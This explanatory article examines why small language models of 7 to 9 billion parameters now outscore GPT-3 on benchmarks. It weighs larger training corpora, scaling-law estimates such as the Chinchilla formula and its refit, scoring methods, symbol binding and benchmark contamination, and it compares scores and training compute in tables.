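# Why small language models now outscore GPT-3: real capability gains and benchmark contamination

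## GPT-3, small models and how test scores are produced

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, which OpenAI presented in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Small language models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, now outscore it on many standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is puzzling because a model one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3 has much less room to store what it learns, and within OpenAI's own series the larger versions usually did better. The small models may have improved, or the tests may have been compromised, most obviously by their questions appearing in the training text. Both can be true of the same model on the same test. Working out how much each contributes requires some knowledge of what GPT-3 was and how a test turns a model's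 output into a score.

### GPT-3's size, data and training

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was 2,048 tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training mix. Another 22% came from a smaller collection of linked web pages, 16% from two collections of books and about 3% from Wikipedia. The team filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained to distinguish curated text from raw web text, and kept mostly pages that resembled curated text. They also repeated the sources they trusted. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, so OpenAI still had unused text when it stopped at 300 billion tokens.

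GPT-3 was a very large model trained on a fairly modest amount of text because its design followed a theory about loss. A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, text and computation grow. It concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of computation was to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text.

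The amount of computation is easy to estimate. Each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way through the model, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

which for GPT-3 gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches the same total at 7.5 trillion tokens. So a small model need not have been cheap to train, and "one twenty-fifth the size" describes the finished product better than it describes the effort behind it.

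GPT-3 was also a base model, meaning that it had only been pretrained on text. Brown and colleagues deliberately tested it without changing its parameters. Most models people use today have also had post-training, which is further training to follow instructions or reason in steps. A post-trained small model that beats GPT-3 therefore differs from it in at least two ways besides size.

### Four standard tests

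Four benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests, recur in comparisons with GPT-3.

- **MMLU** has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect them from free online sources, practice exams among them.
- **HellaSwag** gives the start of a scene or a set of instructions and four possible endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, generated the wrong endings by machine and kept those that fooled other models, though people still choose correctly more than 95% of the time.
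- **GSM8K** consists of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write them from scratch.
- **MATH** contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, measured GPT-3 at 5.2%.

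OpenAI's GPT-3 series includes a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the full GPT-3, which makes it a useful control for comparisons with today's small models. It scored 24.9% on MMLU, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions, while the full GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Today's small models therefore beat GPT-3 because of something this 2020 model lacked.

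At the time, larger models looked like the way forward. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend they saw and estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH. Cobbe and colleagues made a similar projection, which they called naive, of 10¹⁶ parameters for 80% on GSM8K. Small models have since passed both scores. The projections varied only model size, and the later gains evidently came from changes in training methods.

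### From a prompt to a score

A test begins with a prompt, the text given to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, sometimes with an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, usually five for MMLU and ten to a hundred in many of GPT-3's original tests. The examples show the model what kind of answer should follow, but they don't change its parameters.

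The model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and evaluators have several ways to read an answer from them. An invented example is the question "Which gas do green plants take from the air to make sugar?", with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium.

Under cloze scoring the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:", but no options. The evaluator appends each option in turn and checks how likely the model finds it as a continuation. Under multiple-choice scoring the prompt lists all four options with their letters, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. A model might produce these (equally invented) figures:

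| Option | Cloze: probability of the text | Cloze: log-probability per token | Multiple choice: probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | 0.22 | −1.51 | 0.40 |
| B. carbon dioxide | 0.18 | −0.86 | 0.25 |
| C. nitrogen | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.20 |
| D. helium | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.10 |

Oxygen has the higher raw probability, but only because "carbon dioxide" is two tokens long and its probability is the product of two numbers (0.20 for "carbon", then 0.90 for "dioxide"). Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens corrects for length and gives carbon dioxide, the right answer, the higher score. Brown and colleagues scored most of GPT-3's multiple-choice tests this way. For a few, they instead divided the answer's probability by its probability after only the prompt "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are rare in any context.

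The last column shows the same model getting the same question wrong. It puts most weight on "A". If it tends to choose "A" regardless of which answer is listed there, moving carbon dioxide to the top of the list would make its answer correct without any change in its knowledge of plants.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it chose "A", pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it chose "A" again, which was now French beans. They say it lacked symbol binding, the ability to connect an answer with the letter that stands for it. There is some evidence that models do this in a separate step from choosing the answer. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), researchers trained small classifiers on models' internal states.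 The classifiers could identify the position of the chosen option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but they could identify the letter it would output only later.

Multiple-choice scoring can lower a model's score by many points. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, GPT-3 got 57.4% with the best form of cloze scoring and 41.4% with multiple-choice scoring. Robinson and colleagues also tested InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. Its cloze score was 58.4%, one point higher than GPT-3's, but its multiple-choice score was 77.4%, 36 points higher. The extra training probably didn't teach it that much science, since its cloze score barely rose. Still, the two scores don't perfectly separate knowledge of science from skill with the multiple-choice format, because cloze scoring has its own flaws. It favors natural-sounding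 text, gives the model no chance to compare the options, and can't properly assess an option such as "none of the above".

Base models can also pick up symbol binding during pretraining. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, followed an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens its multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance, although cloze scoring already showed that it had learned something. After that point the multiple-choice score climbed past the cloze score. The small GPT-3 stopped at 300 billion tokens, so its 24.9% may say as much about the letters as about its knowledge. (The two models had different training data, so this is a guess.)

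The scoring method that gives the higher score also depends on the test. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) averaged the zero-shot scores of 22 recent models. On MMLU, the average was 63.6% with multiple-choice scoring and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, it was 34.4% with multiple-choice scoring and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Many MMLU questions make little sense without the answer options, whereas HellaSwag's task of picking the next sentence of a story is close to what models learn in pretraining.

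These differences matter because evaluators often have not used the same method or named the one they used. Gu and colleagues point to two published scores for Meta's Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, another science test. Both are labelled "25-shot", but one is 78.6%, from multiple-choice scoring, and the other is 60.2%, from cloze scoring. An 18-point lead over GPT-3 could therefore come from a difference in method alone. Smaller differences in method also affect scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces a dispute over Meta's older LLaMA 65B to one of these. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU when it had to produce the right letter and 48.8% when the software compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together.

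For GSM8K and MATH, the model writes out a solution instead of choosing a letter, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. Guessing rarely gives the right answer, but the form of the response still affects the score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final number without working, its GSM8K score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

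### What a higher score can mean

Suppose, then, that a small model answers the plant question correctly, under the same scoring method, and GPT-3 does not.

The least flattering explanation is contamination, the presence of test questions or their equivalents in the training data. The training data may include an exact duplicate, such as a quiz page with the same question and its answer. It may also include a semantic duplicate, such as "From which part of the air do leaves build glucose?", which shares hardly any words with the test question but is enough to solve it. GPT-3 is not a clean baseline either, because a bug in OpenAI's filter left some test material in its training data.

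The model may instead have been trained to do well on that kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the test during training, short of using the test's own questions. Examples include mixing thousands of other four-option questions into the pretraining text and, more subtly, choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider the practice legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and object only to interpreting the resulting scores as if every model had received the same amount of such training.

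Practice can also produce shallow generalisation, in which a model improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. A real capability gain also carries over to related tasks. A model that has learned how photosynthesis works should get the plant question right in any wording and under any sensible scoring method, and should do better on other plant biology questions.

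These categories overlap. Symbol binding helps on every multiple-choice test, so it carries over to other tests, but not to tasks without lettered options. A single school revision page that explains photosynthesis and ends with a quiz can supply the fact, the practice and the leaked question.

Even with clean categories, the shares would not add up neatly. Imagine a four-option test on which a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, attaches the right letter to a known answer with probability b, and guesses otherwise. Its expected score is

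kb + (1 − kb)/4

An older model with k = 0.4 and b = 0.5 scores 40%, and a newer one with k = 0.6 and b = 0.9 scores 65.5%, a gain of 25.5 points. Better knowledge (k) alone would have added 7.5 points and better binding (b) alone 12. The other 6 points arise only because both improved. No experiment can assign those 6 points to one cause, because they depend on the model both knowing the answer and choosing the correct letter.

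A leaked question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have missed it, so the same contamination adds more points to a weaker model's score. If a random tenth of the questions had leaked and each model had memorised them all, the older model would gain 6 points and the newer one about 3.5.

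## What the scores show, benchmark by benchmark

The oldest figures in the comparison come from OpenAI's own tests. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 chose the right ending for 78.9% of HellaSwag's scenes. Brown and colleagues also tested it on LAMBADA, where a model needs the whole passage to predict the last word. GPT-3 got 76.2% right, eight points more than any earlier model. The team that built MMLU later tested GPT-3 with five solved examples in the prompt, and it scored 43.9%.

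Touvron, Lavril and colleagues presented a family of Meta models with 7 to 65 billion parameters in *LLaMA* (2023) and listed many of their scores next to GPT-3's. The best source of MMLU scores for later models is HELM, a Stanford project that runs many developers' models through the same software. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, used the same five examples per subject for every model and published all the prompts and answers. For the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team also ran its own base models and Llama 3 8B through a single pipeline, which included MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Qwen reports a score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, for Qwen3.5 9B (2026), the newest small model covered here.

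| Model | HellaSwag (0-shot) | MMLU (5-shot) | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP (3-shot) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2020) | 78.9 | 43.9 | – | 5.2 | – | Brown and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 76.1 | 35.1 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 17.7 | Touvron and colleagues |
| LLaMA 13B (2023) | 79.2 | 46.9 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 22.0 | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | – | 45.8 | – | – | – | Mai and Liang |
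| Mistral 7B (2023) | – | 56.6 | – | – | – | Mai and Liang |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | – | 66.8 | 55.3 | 20.5 | 48.4 | Mai and Liang for MMLU; *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | – | 74.2 | 85.4 | 49.8 | 63.4 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | – | 76.9 | 89.8 | 60.8 | 69.8 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026), post-trained | – | 91.1 on MMLU-Redux | – | – | – | Qwen |

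The scores are percentages, and every model except Qwen3.5 9B is a base model. For GSM8K and MATH, the Qwen Team put four solved examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out. GPT-3 has no GSM8K or MBPP score in the table because both tests came out after it. LAMBADA has no column because only GPT-3 would have a score.

### When small models overtook GPT-3

The claim that small models beat GPT-3 goes back to the LLaMA paper, which states that LLaMA-13B "outperforms GPT-3 on most benchmarks". The paper's tables support this, though the margins are often narrow. They include GPT-3 scores for eleven tests, and the 13-billion-parameter model leads on nine of them. It trails by about one point on OpenBookQA and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. It leads by 0.3 points on HellaSwag and by three points on MMLU, where it is slightly behind in science and mathematics subjects. The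 only large gap is on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. LLaMA-13B scores 78.1% on it and GPT-3 scores 60.5%.

LLaMA 7B had not overtaken GPT-3. It trailed by 2.8 points on HellaSwag and 8.8 on MMLU. It also trailed on PIQA, OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), though by less than half a point on two of these four. It led on BoolQ, the easier half of ARC and both levels of RACE, a reading exam for Chinese school pupils learning English. So in February 2023, the small LLaMA model that outscored GPT-3 overall was LLaMA 13B, which is almost twice the size of the models now called small. Neither LLaMA model matched GPT-3's 5.2% on MATH.

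LLaMA 7B is more impressive when compared with the smaller version of GPT-3 that also has 6.7 billion parameters. Both have 32 layers and the same width, so they are nearly the same model trained differently. LLaMA 7B scored 35.1% on MMLU, while the smaller GPT-3 scored at chance.

Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B had passed GPT-3 on MMLU by July 2023, but only by 1.9 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a score is about 0.4 points, and the gap is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of questions. But a difference in prompts or software could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is fairer to call the two models level. Mistral 7B, released that autumn, is the first model in the table with a clear lead, 12.7 points by HELM's figure and 16.2 by Mistral's own. Llama 3 8B followed in April 2024 with a lead of 23 points on MMLU and four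 times GPT-3's score on MATH.

Not every recent small model outscores GPT-3. OLMo 7B, an open model from early 2024, got 29.5% on MMLU in HELM's run, far below GPT-3 and below the LLaMA 7B of a year before. Two even smaller models, both released in spring 2025, differ more sharply. The Qwen Team measured Google's Gemma 3 1B at 26.3% on MMLU and 2.2% on GSM8K, and its own Qwen3 0.6B at 52.8% and 59.6%. The Qwen model has about one 290th of GPT-3's parameters and beats it on MMLU by nine points, while the larger Gemma model is barely better than guessing. The higher scores therefore came from something that some developers did and others didn't, or did much less of.

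### Where the lead is large and where it is small

HellaSwag scores have risen least. LLaMA 7B scored below GPT-3 and LLaMA 13B level with it, and much larger models did not get far ahead either. The biggest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, scored 84.2%, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 83.4%. PaLM is three times the size of GPT-3 and gained only 4.5 points over it, so a small model is unlikely to gain many more. With cloze scoring, the 22 recent models in Lee and colleagues' study averaged less than GPT-3 did in 2020, although the models differ widely and some will score well above it.

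On MMLU, by contrast, Qwen3 8B leads GPT-3 by 33 points, and on MATH by almost 56. GPT-3 has no matching score for GSM8K or code, but PaLM's scores give a rough upper limit. PaLM beat GPT-3 on every test for which Touvron and colleagues list both, except OpenBookQA, so GPT-3 probably would not have outscored it on GSM8K or code. PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MBPP. Llama 3 8B nearly matches PaLM on GSM8K and beats it by more than 11 points on MBPP, while Qwen3 8B beats it by about 33 points on both.

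Some of this unevenness comes from the tests themselves. GPT-3 already got 78.9% on HellaSwag, and people get about 95%, so at most 16 or 17 points were left to win. On MMLU, 56 points were left. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of GPT-3's errors a newer model avoids:

share of errors removed = (new score − GPT-3's score) / (100 − GPT-3's score)

LLaMA 65B leads GPT-3 by 5.3 points on HellaSwag and 19.5 on MMLU. As shares of GPT-3's errors, those leads are 25% and 35%, a much milder contrast. By the same measure, Qwen3 8B's lead is 59% on both MMLU and MATH, although its lead in points is far larger on MATH. Small models therefore improved a great deal at both exam questions and mathematics, and the raw points don't show that they improved more at mathematics.

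Headroom alone cannot explain the uneven gains, because the initial gaps also differed. In early 2023, LLaMA 7B was within three points of GPT-3 on HellaSwag but nearly nine behind on MMLU. A test's age doesn't fully explain the differences either, since BoolQ is older than GPT-3 and was the test on which LLaMA 7B had its largest lead. LLaMA 7B was also mostly still behind on questions that required recalling facts without a text to consult. Any explanation of why small models got better has to account for large gains on exam questions, mathematics and code within about two years, and much smaller gains in choosing how a story continues.

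Comparisons with GPT-3 also depend on which tests developers report. The Qwen Team ran its base models on 15 benchmarks, which did not include HellaSwag or LAMBADA. It is reasonable to drop a test on which all strong models score about the same, but comparisons with GPT-3 now rest mostly on tests where the lead is large. GSM8K may be dropped next, since recent scores on it are close together. *No Second Run* (2026) gives a score of 92.8% for 801-30B-A3B, a new base model that stores 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token (so it needs little compute for its size, but is not small in the sense used here). The Qwen Team had measured a base model of the same design at 91.8% eighteen months earlier.

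### How comparable the figures are

The numbers in the table come from different teams, and the GPT-3 row is the weakest part. Touvron and colleagues copied GPT-3's scores from earlier papers and set them beside their own measurements, which used different software. On HellaSwag, Brown and colleagues corrected for the length of each ending in tokens, while Touvron and colleagues corrected for length in characters, which can favor a different ending. A lead of 0.3 points obtained this way is not meaningful, and even LLaMA 7B's deficit of 2.8 points is hard to interpret.

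LAMBADA is worse for comparison because GPT-3's score depends heavily on the prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained only the passage, with nothing to indicate that the next word had to end it. Brown and colleagues also tried a fill-in-the-blank format, with a gap at the end of each passage and an arrow pointing to the missing word. GPT-3's score dropped to 72.5% with one solved example and rose to 86.4% with several. The smallest GPT-3 model lost almost 20 points when the format included several examples. A small model that scored 80% today would be ahead of GPT-3 or behind it, depending on which of OpenAI's three figures was used.

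The test material also differed, because OpenAI used its own variant of LAMBADA. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model comparable in size to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. With GPT-3's style of prompt, T0 scored 27.8% on the official LAMBADA and 40.5% on OpenAI's variant. The T0 team suspected that part of the remaining gap to GPT-3 came from LAMBADA passages in GPT-3's training data, and excluded LAMBADA from its evaluation.

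MMLU scores are more reliable. Mai and Liang compared their HELM results with the developers' own and found differences of up to five points, but for models of 6 to 8 billion parameters the two figures agree to within two points, except for Mistral's. They attribute the larger gaps to unpublished prompts and special prompting methods. Google, for instance, advertised 90.0% for Gemini Ultra using a method that draws on several lines of reasoning, while the ordinary five-shot prompt gave 83.7%. HELM makes the model write out a letter, whereas the software behind GPT-3's 43.9% only compared the probabilities of the four letters. A model that would start its answer with some other word loses the point under HELM's rule but may keep it under the older one. Any bias this introduces probably works against the small models.

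Meta measured Llama 3 8B at 66.6% on MMLU, Stanford at 66.8% and the Qwen Team at 66.6%. Because these scores agree to within a fraction of a point, careless scoring does not explain the model's 23-point lead over GPT-3. The lead could still come from practice with lettered options, which would help the model similarly with all three teams' prompts.

Some researchers still report MMLU scores without using lettered options. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives the model no examples in the prompt and scores it by the likelihood of the answer text, a form of cloze scoring. Cloze scoring tends to give much lower MMLU scores, so the results can't be compared with GPT-3's 43.9%.

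The number of attempts also affects math scores. When Touvron and colleagues had LLaMA 7B attempt each MATH problem 256 times and took its most common answer, its score rose from 2.9% to 6.9%, passing GPT-3's 5.2% with no change to the model. These differences are tiny compared with Qwen3 8B's score of 60.8%, but they leave the ranking of the 2020 and 2023 models on MATH uncertain.

Qwen3.5 9B, in the last row of the table, scores 91.1% on MMLU-Redux, while the Qwen Team measured the Qwen3 8B base model at 76.2%. Qwen3.5 9B has had post-training, so the 15-point gap combines the effects of post-training, a newer round of pretraining and an extra billion parameters. Qwen's figures also put Qwen3.5 9B level with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, which scores 91.0%. That is a better comparison than one with GPT-3, because both models have had post-training.

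Post-training can also lower a model's scores. Liang, Mai and colleagues found in *HELM Lite* that assistant models tend to answer at length and ignore the format of the examples, so a strict scoring program marks some of their correct answers wrong. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 for this reason. A small base model may have a slight advantage over an assistant on such tests because it copies the format of the examples.

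### Running GPT-3 again

Outside researchers cannot solve this by testing GPT-3 and today's small models with the same software, because OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters and no longer offers the model. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire "davinci", the name under which it sold access to the full GPT-3. From the shutdown date, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives as 4 January 2024, requests for "davinci" would automatically go to a newer model, davinci-002. A test run in 2024 or later and labelled "GPT-3 (davinci)" may therefore have used a different model.

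Researchers who write new benchmark questions today can test small models on them, but can no longer test GPT-3. If a small model scores ten points lower than it did on the old questions, the new ones may be harder, or the model may have memorised some of the old ones. GPT-3's score on the new questions would have helped to separate these explanations. Without it, researchers can only use another model as a stand-in.

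davinci-002 looks like the natural choice, since OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as a replacement for GPT-3's base models. But it replaced both davinci and curie, a smaller and cheaper model, and cost $2 per million tokens. OpenAI had charged $20 for text-davinci-001, one of the instruction-following models in the GPT-3 series. Hardware and software had become cheaper to run in the meantime, but a tenfold drop suggests that davinci-002 was also a smaller model.

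davinci-002's training data is a bigger problem. Its knowledge runs to September 2021, while the web pages in GPT-3's training data stop in 2019. The MMLU and MATH datasets came out between those dates. GPT-3's training data may include individual MMLU questions from the websites they came from, but it cannot include the published dataset. davinci-002's training data could include it, which makes the model a poor control for contamination. This now matters little in practice, because endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a community-maintained list, gives 28 September 2026 as the day davinci-002 went offline. OpenAI says that developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but that is little help to someone who wants to check a published score.

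That leaves two models of GPT-3's size, both from 2022. Anyone can download BLOOM-176B, from the research collaboration BigScience, while Meta gave researchers access to its OPT-175B on request. Touvron and colleagues say neither is competitive with PaLM 62B or Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. But GPT-3 wasn't competitive with those models either, at least on MMLU, where PaLM 62B scored 53.7% and Chinchilla 67.5%, so the comparison doesn't show whether BLOOM and OPT are as good as GPT-3.

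A stand-in that matches GPT-3 on the old tests may still score differently on a new one. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scores within a point of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, but its 60.0% on MMLU is 16 points higher. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the large quantity of books in Gopher's training data may be the reason. OPT and BLOOM also had different training data from GPT-3, so they too could match it on a few old tests and differ on a new one.

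If a small model beats OPT-175B, which is the same size as GPT-3, on questions written last month, neither model could have memorised the questions. That is good evidence that parameter count alone doesn't decide the result, though GPT-3's own score on those questions is still unknown.

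## More training tokens

The most obvious difference between GPT-3 and today's small models is the amount of text they were trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, while Meta trained LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a first stage of over 30 trillion tokens, a second of about 5 trillion and a last one of hundreds of billions. Qwen3 8B was therefore trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens, about 120 times as many as GPT-3. The extra text may be enough to make up for having fewer parameters. Researchers have measured how loss depends on model size and the amount of training text, and one can use their results to estimate how much text that would take, but the estimate depends heavily on whose measurements one uses.

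### Why a small model keeps improving

Training corrects the parameters slightly after each batch of text, so more text means more corrections. More text also contains more examples of rare material. A fact that appears once in every billion tokens would appear about 300 times in GPT-3's training and about 15,000 times in Llama 3 8B's. A model learns common patterns such as basic grammar early, so later gains come increasingly from rare material, and each requires more text than the last.

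Small models do keep improving with more training text, though. Touvron and colleagues noticed that LLaMA 7B was still improving at the end of its training on one trillion tokens. Meta's launch post for Llama 3, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3*, reports that the 8B model improved "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the text improved it by about the same amount. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) looked for a plateau by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and others on up to 1,000, without repeating any text, and the loss was still falling at the end.

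### Why developers overtrain

Training a small model for this long takes more compute than a larger model would need to reach the same loss. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. The lowest loss for that budget comes from a model of intermediate size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find that size. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter.

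Kaplan and colleagues, whose advice OpenAI followed for GPT-3, had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the model and normally shrinks during training. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for all its models and measured losses partway through, when the corrections were still large. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. This made training on less text look less effective than it is, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

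The DeepMind team then tested its advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU. This is good evidence that more training text can make up for fewer parameters, at least when the larger model was trained on as little text as Gopher. GPT-3 also had too little text for its size, with 1.7 tokens per parameter compared with about 1.1 for Gopher. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

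Meta deliberately departed from the rule in the other direction with Llama 3 8B, training it on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the smaller models were trained for much longer than is compute-optimal because they then perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same amount of computation to run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running the finished model takes about two. A developer trains the model once but has to run it every time anyone uses it. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about one twenty-second of the operations GPT-3 needs for each token.

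Sardana and colleagues compare a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one that reaches the same loss by training on more text. Suppose users will put 2 trillion tokens through the model over its lifetime. Serving them would take 5.2 × 10²² operations with the larger model and 2.8 × 10²² with the smaller one. The smaller model needs more training, but the developer still saves 1.7 × 10²² operations overall, 17% of the total. This estimate is probably too high, because it relies on the DeepMind team's published constants, which (as explained below) overstate what extra text can do. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds another reason to overtrain. If users will sample many answers to each question, using less compute per answer matters even more.

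### Compute used in training

The table estimates training compute for the models compared earlier, using C ≈ 6 × N × D. For GPT-3, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 300 billion | 45 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.04 |
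| GPT-3 175B | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 143 | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B are small to store and run, but training them took more compute than training GPT-3. It is not very surprising that a model trained with five times as much compute as GPT-3 outscores it.

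However, compute can't fully explain these scores. LLaMA 13B outscored GPT-3 on most tests with a quarter of its compute, and Llama 2 7B matched it on MMLU with about the same fraction. Qwen3 0.6B, which beats GPT-3 on MMLU by nine points, used less than half. Some of this efficiency comes from the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and their formula can be used to estimate how much.

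### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their training runs in one equation for the loss, usually called the Chinchilla formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can foresee every next word. The second is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having learned from only D tokens. More text shrinks only the third term, so a small model's loss keeps falling with more text but levels off at a higher value than a large model's.

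For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and D is 300 billion. The size penalty is 0.061 and the text penalty is 0.251, for a loss of about 2.00. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a size penalty of 0.183 and a text penalty of 0.179, for a loss of about 2.05. So the formula puts LLaMA 7B slightly behind GPT-3, which matches the results of most tests.

To draw level, the 7B model must bring its text penalty down to whatever GPT-3's two penalties leave after its own size penalty. That is 0.312 − 0.183, or about 0.13, and solving for D gives

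D = (410.7 / 0.13)^(1/0.28) ≈ 3.2 trillion tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on almost five times that amount. Its predicted loss is 1.95, which is lower than GPT-3's. By this calculation, more training text is enough to explain why small models now predict text better than GPT-3.

### The refit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the formula. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

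There were two errors. The published paper rounded the exponent on D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger problem was that DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the training runs where it should have summed them, and as a result stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead DeepMind authors confirmed this. Run to completion on the recovered data, the fit is

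L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

and the same comparison now looks like this:

| | GPT-3, original | 7B on 1 trillion, original | GPT-3, refit | 7B on 1 trillion, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.061 | 0.183 | 0.059 | 0.182 |
| Text penalty | 0.251 | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Predicted loss | 2.002 | 2.052 | 2.009 | 2.084 |

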